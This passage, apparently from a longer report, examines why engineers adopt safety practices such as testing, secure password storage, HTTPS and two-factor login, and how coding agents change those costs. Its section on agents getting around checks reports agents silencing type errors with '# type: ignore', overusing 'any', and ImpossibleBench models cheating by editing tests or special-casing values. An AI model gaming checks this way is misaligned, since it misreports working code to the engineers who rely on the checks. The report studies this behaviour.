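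Much of the disagreement may arise because the studies compared test-driven development with different ways of working. Santos and colleagues reviewed 36 earlier studies, whose results ranged from 39 percent lower quality to 267 percent higher. Most of these, including the Microsoft study, used a comparison group that wrote the whole program before testing it. In the 12 new experiments, the comparison group also worked in small steps, but wrote the tests for each piece just after the code instead of just before. The benefit the earlier studies found could therefore have come from working in small steps and testing often, which both groups in the new experiments did.

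*A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016) analysed detailed recordings of 39 professionals working on 82 programming tasks. Developers who worked in shorter and steadier cycles of testing and coding tended to write better code, but it made no important difference whether they wrote the test or the code first. Quality scores were about 14 points out of 100 higher with 8-minute cycles than with cycles of about 50 minutes. This doesn't establish that short cycles improve code, since better programmers may prefer to work in small steps. Cycle length, steadiness and the amount of code tidying together explained only about 12 percent of the variation in quality.

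Experience could also explain some of the disagreement, because test-driven development may help only after a lot of practice. None of the participants in the 12 experiments had used it before, and they had two and a half hours for each task. The case studies often followed teams for months or years, and Santos and colleagues found that longer studies tended to report better results. But the longer studies were mostly case studies, which have weaker controls, so it is hard to tell whether the extra time or the weaker controls made the difference.

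Testing often and in small steps probably helps, while writing the tests before or after the code probably makes little difference, at least for beginners. If so, a developer who tests each piece soon after writing it loses little by ignoring test-driven development. But Beller and colleagues' recordings suggest that many developers don't test soon after writing code either.

### Why continuous integration spread

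Continuous integration has spread much further than test-driven development. Hilton, Tunnell and colleagues (2016) found in *Usage, Costs, and Benefits of Continuous Integration in Open-Source Projects* that about 40 percent of 34,000 popular GitHub projects used it, rising to 70 percent among the most popular. Popular projects have more to gain from it because they have more contributors, whose changes are more likely to conflict, so the link with popularity doesn't show that continuous integration makes projects succeed.

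The main attraction of continuous integration is an engineering benefit. When several people change the same program, each change may work alone but fail in combination. *Continuous integration in a social-coding world* (2015) describes the aim as faster development and better software through fewer such failures. Rahman, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing The Influence of Continuous Integration*, studied 150 open source projects and saw the expected benefits after the projects adopted it.

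Continuous integration also takes little effort for most developers. Once one person sets up the server, it tests everyone's changes, including those of people who would never have run the tests themselves. Beller and colleagues describe developers of the Eclipse editor who couldn't have used their computers while the tests ran on them. These developers submitted their changes untested and let the server run the tests. It emailed them if a test failed, and the project accepted a change only if the tests passed.

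A continuous integration server takes about 20 minutes on average for the Java projects on one popular service, while most tests in an editor finish within seconds. The server also runs only the tests it is given, so a project can have continuous integration and still miss most of its faults because its tests are weak.

### Mutation testing at Google

Mutation testing can find weak tests, but in its usual form it produces far too many results to review. If a tool can alter each line of a 10,000-line program in three ways, it creates 30,000 mutants. Even if the tests catch 90 percent of them, 3,000 survive. Reviewing these at five minutes each would take a developer 250 hours, and many would not matter.

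The Google engineers Petrović and Ivanković made the practice tolerable by discarding most of this output. *Sentinel* (2021), a paper on reducing the number of mutants, describes their approach. Their tool alters only code a developer has just changed, creates at most one mutant for each line that the tests run, and shows the results during code review, where Google's static analysis warnings had also worked best. It also skips lines that developers' feedback suggests are uninteresting, which the engineers call "arid". A line that only logs a message might be arid, since few people would want a test for the message's exact wording.

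Researchers usually report a mutation score, the share of all mutants that the tests catch. Google creates only some of the possible mutants, so it doesn't use this score to judge its tests. It gives developers a few suggestions they might act on instead of measuring the whole program's tests. This resembles its use of effective false positives to judge static analysis.

The filtering can make testing less useful for safety, because developers' feedback shows which mutants they found worth their time, and they may dismiss one that points to a rare but serious failure. A tool that learns from this feedback would then stop showing similar mutants to everyone.

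### Developers can misjudge their own speed

Developers can misjudge even a tool's effect on speed, which should be easier to notice than its effect on rare failures. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that found this with AI coding tools. The researchers, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks.

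The table shows the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| What developers predicted beforehand | 76 |
| What developers believed afterwards | 80 |
| What the researchers measured | 119 |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. But the developers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster, which is far outside that range. Months of using the tools did little to correct their expectations. One reason may be that a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

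The trial covered tools from the first half of 2025, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the slowdown it found is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4 percent less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR thought the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The second trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most.

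By 2026 the gains at leading AI companies looked much larger. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Starting from this figure, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate assumes that the newer code is as good, line for line, as the older code, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the estimate.

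People may still overestimate the gains. In a survey by METR (2026) of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much it had raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because a developer might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week when the dashboard was hardly worth building. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

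Developers may also notice their own gains more readily than the problems they create for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per change grew several times faster. The person who writes a change with AI benefits most from the speed, while someone else often has to review the change or deal with any incident it causes.

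### When adoption follows a mistaken belief

A useful practice can fail to spread even when it would benefit the engineer, if the engineer underestimates how much work it saves. The hypothetical tool in the first section took 20 hours a year and gave the engineer protection worth 2.5 hours, so the engineer would adopt it if they thought it saved more than 17.5 hours of ordinary work. Suppose it really saves 25 hours, but the engineer thinks it saves 5. The engineer rejects it and misses a net gain of 7.5 hours a year, and everyone else goes without protection worth 47.5 hours.

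Engineers can also make the opposite mistake. If the tool saves 5 hours but the engineer thinks it saves 25, the engineer adopts it and loses a net 12.5 hours a year. Other people still benefit if the tool prevents failures, so an exaggerated reputation can sometimes help a safety practice. But a tool that prevents nothing can spread just as easily, and people may take fewer other precautions because they trust it.

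Companies can correct some of these beliefs by measuring what happens, as Beller and colleagues did with testing time. Measuring is easiest before a tool becomes popular. Once engineers are sure a tool helps them, many will refuse to work without it, which makes a fair comparison difficult, as METR found. It is even harder to measure whether a tool prevents rare failures, and tests of AI systems have the same problem.

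## What defaults and requirements achieve that free choice does not

Engineers who misjudge a safety tool may still use it if it is the default or is required. Defaults and requirements can also spread a practice that saves the adopter no work, although some requirements have had very little effect.

### Why defaults work

People tend to keep a preselected option partly because changing it takes effort. They may also read it as a recommendation from whoever set it, or treat it as something they already have, so that giving it up feels like a loss.

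*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared people who had to opt in to an option with people who had to opt out of it. On average, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. If 30 of 100 engineers would switch on a check themselves, an effect of that size would mean about 57 used it when it was on by default.

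A company can't count on getting the average effect, though. Preselection significantly increased uptake in 46 of the 58 results, made no significant difference in 10 and reduced uptake in 2. About 98 percent of the variation in results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Many of the studies concerned consumer, health or environmental choices, so they are only a loose guide to how engineers treat their tools.

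Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two people rate how strongly each of the three reasons applied to each study's design. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, but effort made no detectable difference. The ratings were rough, and few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out, so effort may still matter a great deal. The result for recommendations suggests that engineers will be more likely to keep a default set by a team they trust.

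The effect of a default may also wear off. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) found that defaults helped most when people decided quickly, and made little or no difference when they took longer. A developer may accept a default within seconds while installing a tool, but has plenty of time to reconsider if the tool then interrupts them every day.

### Asking developers to store passwords securely

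Engineers sometimes neglect a safety practice only because nobody asked for it. For example, a website should store a hash of each password, never the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is very hard to reverse. The website should also mix in random data, called a salt, so that two users with the same password get different hashes. The benefit goes almost entirely to users, and only if someone steals the database.

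Alena Naiakshina and colleagues asked computer science students to write the registration code for a website. None of the students stored passwords securely unless the researchers told them to. Many said they would have stored them securely for a real company. To test this, the researchers hired freelancers online for a similar task (Naiakshina, Danilova et al., 2019, *A Password-Storage Field Study with Freelance Developers*). The freelancers received €100 or €200 and believed they were working for a real start-up, according to Sophos News (2019).

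The researchers asked roughly half of the 43 freelancers to store passwords securely. In their first submissions, 15 of those who hadn't been asked stored passwords as plain text, compared with 3 of those who had. The researchers then asked these 18 to fix the problem. *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices* reports that, even so, only 17 freelancers ended up with secure code and 25 did not. Some used Base64, which rewrites data in other characters and can be reversed by anyone. Others relied on MD5, an outdated hash function.

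Naiakshina and colleagues later repeated the experiment with developers employed by German companies. These developers did better than the students and freelancers, but a direct request still made a significant difference.

Gentler prompts seem to achieve less. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), researchers told some developers to start by writing a specification. Those developers stored passwords only slightly more securely than the rest. Of all the developers in the study, 38 percent remembered to hash the passwords and 14 percent remembered to salt them.

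A request can get developers to attempt a practice they would otherwise skip, but it can't give them the knowledge to do it well. A good default can solve both problems. Django, a Python framework for building websites, hashes and salts passwords automatically, so a developer who uses its standard login system gets secure storage without knowing what a salt is.

### How encryption spread across the web

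HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website so that others on the network can't read or alter it. It protects visitors more than site owners, and for years many owners did without it. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS covered about 30 to 45 percent of page visits in Chrome in 2015, and 95 to 99 percent by around 2020.

To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate from an organisation that browsers trust. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, report that in 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic one. Installing it often took more than an hour, and the owner had to repeat the work when the certificate expired. In December 2015 the non-profit service Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates that software could obtain and renew automatically. By January 2019 it had issued 538 million.

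Browsers then gave site owners more reason to encrypt. In January 2017 Chrome began marking unencrypted pages as "Not secure" if they asked for a password or credit card number. That October it extended the label to unencrypted pages where visitors typed anything, and since July 2018 it has marked all unencrypted sites, according to Search Engine Land's *Nearly half of users have a bad reaction to 'not secure' browser*. Owners had lost nothing when a stranger spied on their visitors, but the warnings could drive those visitors away.

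The warnings can't have started the rise. Felt, Barnes and colleagues found in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* that the encrypted share of desktop browsing grew by more than ten percentage points in 2016, before the first warnings appeared. But Google had already announced the warnings, and some site owners may have acted early. Google's search engine had also begun to favour encrypted sites slightly, and the White House had told federal agencies to use HTTPS.

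The first warning probably sped up the move to encryption. Schechter (2017), in *Next steps toward more connection security*, reports that the share of desktop page visits to unencrypted pages with password or card forms fell by 23 percent in about three months. For comparison, if unencrypted browsing as a whole had fallen from 60 to 50 percent during 2016, the drop would have been 17 percent in a full year. The comparison is rough because sites that handle passwords may have been moving faster than others anyway.

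Free certificates explain little of the change at the largest sites. *Say "yes" to HTTPS* (Schechter, 2017) reports that the number of the top 100 sites using HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 71 in the year to October 2017. But Aas and colleagues found that until about 2019 none of the 100 most popular sites used a free certificate from Let's Encrypt. Certificate prices at the large sellers hadn't fallen either. Because most browsing goes to popular sites, Let's Encrypt protected only 3.6 percent of the encrypted connections by users of Firefox's test version.

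It contributed mainly among small sites, most of which had never used HTTPS before. Web hosting companies mattered a great deal here because they could turn on encryption for all their customers. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) examined the million most popular sites in August 2017. The table covers those outside the top 10,000.

| Where the site was hosted | How its owner got HTTPS | Sites with HTTPS |
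|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Free and automatic | 81% |
| OVH | Free and automatic for new sites | 49% |
| Hetzner | Free on request | 43% |
| GoDaddy | Usually for a fee | 24% |
| Owner's own servers | Owner arranged it | 25% |

Automatic encryption seems to have helped, but OVH did little better than Hetzner, and the companies attract different customers. Sites on their owners' own servers are perhaps more informative. Three-quarters of them still had no HTTPS more than a year and a half after free certificates became available.

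Cheap certificates, hosting defaults and warnings still left some sites unencrypted. Thompson and colleagues say that progress has largely stalled since 2020, and that for many of the organisations responsible for the remaining unencrypted visits, switching isn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention". Google therefore planned to have Chrome ask users for permission before opening any unencrypted public site, starting in October 2026. It could consider this only because so few of these sites were left. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week.

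### Compulsory two-factor login

Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. An attacker who takes over one developer's account can insert malicious code into programs that thousands of people use. Those users bear most of the harm, while the developer has to complete the extra login step.

In May 2022, when two-factor authentication was optional for most users of the code-hosting site GitHub, about 16.5 percent of active users had it, according to GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer*. GitHub began to require it in March 2023, starting with the people whose accounts could do the most damage if compromised. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95 percent of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 complied.

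These percentages describe different groups, so comparing them overstates the change on the site as a whole. Among all active contributors, including those the rule didn't cover, use of two-factor login rose by 54 percent. If 16.5 percent of them used it at the start, only about 25 percent did afterward.

In May 2023, the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which programmers download Python libraries, required two-factor login only of the people who maintained its most critical projects, and just 38,248 of its 704,458 users had it (The Hacker News, 2023). From January 1, 2024, PyPI required it of everyone who uploaded files or managed a project (PyPI, 2024). By that August, more than 140,000 users had it, including about 80 percent of those who had logged in since January (PyPI, *Safety & Security Engineer*, 2024). The other 20 percent couldn't do anything on the site until they enrolled.

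These platform mandates were easy to enforce because software can check whether an account has two-factor login, and developers who refuse lose access to something they need. GitHub also made compliance easier by redesigning the enrolment process before the rollout, and requests for help with two-factor login fell by a third, even though far more people were using it.

Developers can still meet a requirement with a weak method. EuroPython's *Anatomy of a Phishing Campaign* (2026) describes a fake PyPI site that attackers set up in 2025, which passed users' one-time codes to the real site as they typed them. The codes gave no protection, whereas login methods tied to the real site's address, such as security keys, stopped the attack. At the end of 2025, just over half of PyPI's active users had a method that resists such attacks (PyPI, 2025).

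Code signing has the same problem. A signature lets users check that a package comes from its author. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared signing on sites that distribute software. Nearly every package on Maven, which requires signatures, had one, but only 68.5 percent of the signatures were sound. On Docker Hub, which didn't require signing but provided a dedicated tool for it, all signatures were sound. On Hugging Face, which distributes AI models and had no policy on signing, about 20 percent of signatures were sound. The researchers detected no effect from news of major attacks or from new standards that recommended signing.

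The four sites distribute different kinds of software to different people, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules. But it suggests that a requirement gets people to sign and a good tool gets them to sign correctly. People who had signed once also tended to keep signing, so a requirement may only need to get them to sign the first time.

### A hiring law that produced few audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a government mandate with much weaker results. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have them independently audited every year for racial and sex bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

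For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers (fewer than 5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly to mean that the tool's score is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a person's conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, so a company that says its recruiters merely take the score into account can skip the audit. An outsider who finds no audit results on a company's website can't tell whether the company is exempt, breaking the law or not using such a tool.

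This discretion may also affect which audits the public sees. Nearly all published audits reported results better than a common rule-of-thumb threshold for discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have changed how they used a tool, decided that the law didn't apply, and published nothing.

Enforcement did little to correct this. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. This is unsurprising because applicants rarely know how an employer ranked them. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

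Much of the difference from two-factor login comes from who decides whether someone has complied. PyPI's software checks every account, but in New York each employer decides whether it has complied, and the city seldom checks.

### What AI developers must do about evaluation

The binding rules for frontier AI, the most capable models, make it harder for developers to exempt themselves. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers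 up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A European code of practice describes in more detail how developers should test. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. New York State passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, and its requirements are due to begin in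 January 2027.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, like the American government's advice on memory-safe languages. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), explains that companies signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check.

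Employers can argue that Local Law 144 doesn't apply to them, but a developer can't easily do the same with a threshold based on computing power or revenue. Developers do have discretion over the quality of their tests. California lets each company choose its own tests and decide what results would be too dangerous, and the European standard depends on what counts as the state of the art. The results for code signing suggest that nearly every developer will probably publish an evaluation, but that the evaluations may vary a great deal in quality.

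### When benefit, defaults and requirements can replace one another

A default can keep a practice in use even when engineers gain little from it, provided the practice needs no further attention. Owners of small websites gained little from encryption, but many kept it because their hosting company did all the work. This can't happen with static analysis, because developers have to deal with every warning.

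A requirement can get people to adopt a practice even if they see no benefit in it, as long as compliance is easy to check and refusing has serious consequences, as with two-factor login. If compliance takes skill or judgement, people can do the minimum. An employer that requires a bias audit or a safety evaluation still needs engineers who want to know the result, or an inspector who can recognise a poor test.

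The approaches can also reinforce one another. The hypothetical tool in the first section took 20 hours a year, and in the version that saved 10 hours of ordinary work, the engineer rejected it by a margin of 7.5 hours. If an employer requires the tool but catches only one offender in fifty each year, the penalty must be equivalent to more than 375 hours of the engineer's time to change the decision. If the employer also installs and configures the tool, saving 5 of the 20 hours, the margin shrinks to 2.5 hours and the penalty only has to exceed 125 hours.

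This is a reason to make a practice easier before requiring it. GitHub improved its enrolment process first, and Google fixed existing code before it turned a warning into a compiler error. The requirement can also come first, since it gives toolmakers a guaranteed market and a reason to make compliance cheaper. But toolmakers will compete to satisfy the people who check compliance, and if those people check only that a report exists, the cheapest tool may be one that finds very little.

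## How coding agents change the cost of tests, types and checks

The decision rule in the first section describes an engineer who chooses a safety tool and then does the work of using it. Coding agents now do much of that work. In September 2026, agents opened more than 40 percent of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on GitHub, up from 17 percent in March. These figures come from Rojas (2026), *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, which draws on GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026).

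Agents are also doing more of the work in machine-learning research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the figure rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths itself.

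An engineer still decides what to ask for and whether to accept the result, but an agent may pick the language, write or skip a test, and respond to a warning before anyone reads the code. The agent loses nothing if the program fails. How careful it is depends on its training, its instructions and the checks people have set up.

### Which costs fall

Most of c in the decision rule is hours of human work, and agents can take over many of those hours. Converting the 200-file program in the section on types took 100 hours. If an agent writes the type hints and an engineer spends five minutes checking each file, the job takes about 17 hours of the engineer's time. Tests also take little human time to write, though someone still has to notice when a test is too weak, like the one that checked only 2 times 2.

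Coding agents may also reduce the time engineers lose to learning a strict language. In the earlier Rust example, an engineer lost 120 hours to learning and needed 60 weeks to recover them. If an agent cuts the loss to 30 hours, the engineer recovers it in 15 weeks. But a reviewer still has to know enough Rust to judge an unsafe block.

Agents can also sort warnings. The example tool in the section on static analysis gave 90 true warnings and 99 false ones. If an agent dismisses 90 of the false warnings and, by mistake, 5 of the true ones, developers see 85 true warnings and 9 false ones. That meets Google's 10 percent limit, but nobody looks at the 5 real faults the agent dismissed.

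Coding agents raise some costs. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of projects that adopted the Cursor editor. The study found a large but temporary gain in speed and a lasting increase in static analysis warnings. Some researchers also use up to $23,000 worth of computing power a day on coding agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

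### How an agent uses an error message

A coding agent is a language model running in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a test. Other software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. The loop ends when the model treats the task as complete.

Suppose an agent writes `total_price("4", 3)`, the faulty line from the section on types, in a program with type hints. It runs the type checker mypy, which reports:

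```text
error: Argument 1 to "total_price" has incompatible type "str"; expected "int"
```

The message gives the location and cause of the mistake, so the agent can change `"4"` to `4` and run the checker again. Without type hints or a suitable test, the program would return "444" and the agent would get no sign that anything was wrong.

Getting code past a strict tool such as a compiler takes time, but a coding agent can work through the errors while the engineer does something else. The engineering benefit, b, may also grow, because every mistake the agent fixes by itself is one the engineer doesn't have to find in review.

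Running checks helps an agent correct its code only when a check fails. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark on which three agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed after the program changed but didn't check its new behaviour. A rare failure that no test covers produces no error message, so agents don't make it much easier to prevent.

### Why TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub

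TypeScript, which adds gradual typing to JavaScript, overtook Python and JavaScript on GitHub in August 2025. It had 2.63 million contributors, only about 42,000 more than Python, according to Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025*. The table uses figures from GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) and *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built*.

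| Language | Contributors added in a year | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | More than 1,000,000 | 66% |
| Python | About 850,000 | 49% |
| JavaScript | About 427,000 | 25% |

GitHub argues that AI helped TypeScript because types catch mistakes in code that developers didn't write themselves. Its most striking evidence is that 94 percent of the compilation errors in AI-generated code were type errors. That figure comes from *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025), which tested six fairly small models, whose parameters anyone can download, on short TypeScript programming problems.

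That is a share of compilation errors, not of all failures. A compiler reports mainly syntax errors and type errors, and language models rarely get syntax wrong, so most of the errors were bound to be type errors. Mündler and colleagues also tested a method that stops a model from writing code with type errors. It cut compilation errors by more than half, but when the models wrote programs from scratch, the share that worked rose by only 3.5 percent in relative terms. In one of their examples, the compiler rejected code because it had inferred the wrong type for an empty list, a known limitation of TypeScript that also confuses human experts.

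There are other explanations for TypeScript's rise. GitHub acknowledges that popular website frameworks, including Next.js and Angular, create new projects in TypeScript by default, and it calls its own evidence about AI "correlative". Agents started 17 percent of pull requests in March 2026 and presumably a smaller share during TypeScript's rise in the year to August 2025, although many developers were already using AI to complete their code.

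Languages that don't require types also grew, which suggests that types were not the main attraction. Python, where types are optional, grew by almost half, and developers used it for nearly half of all new AI projects. Use of Bash, a language for short scripts that has almost no type checking, rose by 206 percent in AI-generated projects, according to GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development*. Idan Gazit, who leads GitHub's research team, explains there that few developers like writing Bash and can now leave it to an agent. He also says that models are best at languages with a lot of existing code, which would favour TypeScript even if types made no difference.

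AI probably contributed to TypeScript's growth, and types may be part of the reason. But framework defaults and the amount of existing code could also explain much of that growth, and GitHub, which sells an AI coding assistant, hasn't separated these effects.

### What agents choose when nobody names a tool

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) had models write the initial code for projects that suited fast languages such as C++ and Rust. In 23 of 40 cases, the models used Python more than any other language. These were older models, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI by itself moves software toward stricter languages.

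Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests in real projects without naming any tool. The agent's most common choice was to write something from scratch, which it did in 12 of 20 tool categories. The count favors this choice because it can fit any category, while most products fit only one. When asked for feature flags, which turn a feature on for only some users, the agent built its own system instead of recommending an existing service.

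Code written from scratch can lack the protections of a good default. For example, if an agent writes its own login system instead of using Django's, passwords get only the protections the agent includes. Amplifying, which published the study, says that the tool the agent picks is the one that ships, and the engineer may never learn that there was a choice.

### Whether agents write tests

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,387 pull requests in which agents changed a program's code, and found that 49.6 percent also changed its tests. People often skip tests too, so this figure alone doesn't show whether agents skip them more often.

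*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents added or changed tests in 23 percent of their commits (saved sets of changes), compared with 13 percent of non-agent commits. But agents' test commits more often added mocks, which are stand-ins for parts of a program, such as a fake payment service. A test that uses a mock can pass even if the real service behaves differently.

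Milanese and colleagues made the most careful comparison, covering 114,134 accepted pull requests in 391 Java projects. Overall, about 60 percent of the pull requests changed tests, whether or not an agent had taken part. But for changes of the same size within the same project, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high with an agent, which would raise a 59 percent chance to about 70 percent. The overall figures don't show this difference, presumably because the projects that used agents most tended to change tests less often.

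When agents work on tests, they mostly add new ones. Pull requests involving agents were less likely than people's to change or delete existing tests. In the 95 projects they could build, the researchers found no difference between the two groups in how much of the new code the tests ran. All of these pull requests had passed review, so the results may make agents look better than they are if reviewers rejected pull requests with poor tests.

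Dipongkor and colleagues found that tests missed 81 percent of the lines agents added inside error-handling blocks in Python and 86 percent in Java, though the Java figure covers only 43 lines. This gap matters more for safety because such code runs mainly when something has already gone wrong. The study had no human comparison, so people may neglect to test this code too.

### How agents get around checks

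An agent that sees the mypy error above can also make it disappear without fixing anything:

```python
total_price("4", 3)  # type: ignore
```

The comment tells mypy to ignore errors on that line. The check now passes, and the function still returns "444".

TypeScript's `any`, like Python's `Any`, turns off most checking of a value. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 type-related pull requests by agents with 269 by people. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, nine times as often as people, who averaged 0.24. Agents also more often used other features that bypass type checks.

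The true difference may be smaller, because Lee and colleagues counted uses per pull request, not per line, and the agents' pull requests may simply have been larger. That could also explain why they contained at least twice as many different advanced type features. Results varied by agent, and GitHub's Copilot removed more uses of `any` than it added.

Lee and colleagues worried that reviewers were letting these problems through, because projects accepted 46 percent of the agents' pull requests and only 25 percent of the people's. But most of the people's pull requests had no decision yet. Projects had rejected less than 3 percent of them, compared with 43 percent of the agents'. Among pull requests with a decision, projects accepted about 52 percent of the agents' and 91 percent of the people's.

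*ImpossibleBench* (2025) checks whether models evade tests in ways that look deliberate. Its programming tasks have tests that no honest solution can pass, so a model that passes must have cheated. For example, the instructions might say to multiply price by quantity while a test requires 4 times 3 to equal 13. An agent could pass by editing the test or by adding a special case for those two numbers. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger ones generally cheated more.

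This doesn't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because few real tasks are impossible. The models are also more than a year old. Milanese and colleagues found a low rate of test deletion, which is mildly reassuring, but they didn't count special cases written to satisfy a test. In the decision rule, an agent that silences a check lowers both c, because the engineer spends less time on the tool, and r, because the tool prevents fewer failures.

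### Instructions to agents as defaults

Engineers can influence much of this in advance. Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, attributes agents' choices to training data, the project's environment, vendors' influence and settings users control. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* advises companies to publish template projects because AI tools copy the patterns they find.

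Suppose a company has 200 engineers, and one of them spends two hours writing an instruction for every agent to add type hints and run the tests before finishing. That works out to 36 seconds per engineer. Without the instruction, each engineer would have to decide separately whether these practices were worth the trouble. The instruction works as a default, and it can keep working for practices that need attention every day, where defaults for people often fail.

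An instruction is weaker than a rule that software enforces. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether asking for type safety reduces the use of `any`, and an agent may still silence a check to finish a task. The company can make this harder by running the tests on a server, blocking changes that fail, and requiring a person to approve any edit to the tests or the checker's settings. These rules are an employer mandate, but following them takes engineers less work than it used to because agents do most of it.

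Companies that make coding agents can set defaults for far more people than any employer can. If one company's agent runs a security check before finishing a task, engineers at thousands of companies may start using the check without having heard of it. A poor default would spread just as widely. These companies have a commercial reason to include checks that help users finish their work, but less reason to include slow checks that mainly protect people other than the user.

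## Evaluation by the engineers who build AI systems

The earlier test for `total_price` checks for one right answer, and the function returns the same number every time. An AI system that answers customers' emails can write many acceptable replies, and it may handle the same email well once and badly the next time. Engineers who build such systems therefore need evaluations, which measure how often a system succeeds across many examples.

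### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation consists of a set of tasks, the model or agent that attempts them, and a scorer that decides whether each attempt succeeded. The scorer can be a short program, a person, or another AI model, which engineers call a judge. Because a model's output varies, engineers may run each task several times.

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to decide on refund requests. An engineer collects 50 past requests, with the right decision for each, and tests the agent on them. It gets 40 right, or 80 percent. The engineer then rewrites the prompt, the written instructions the agent receives with every request, and the agent gets 43 right, or 86 percent.

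The improvement could easily be luck. If the requests are a random sample, the standard error of a success rate p measured on n tasks is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

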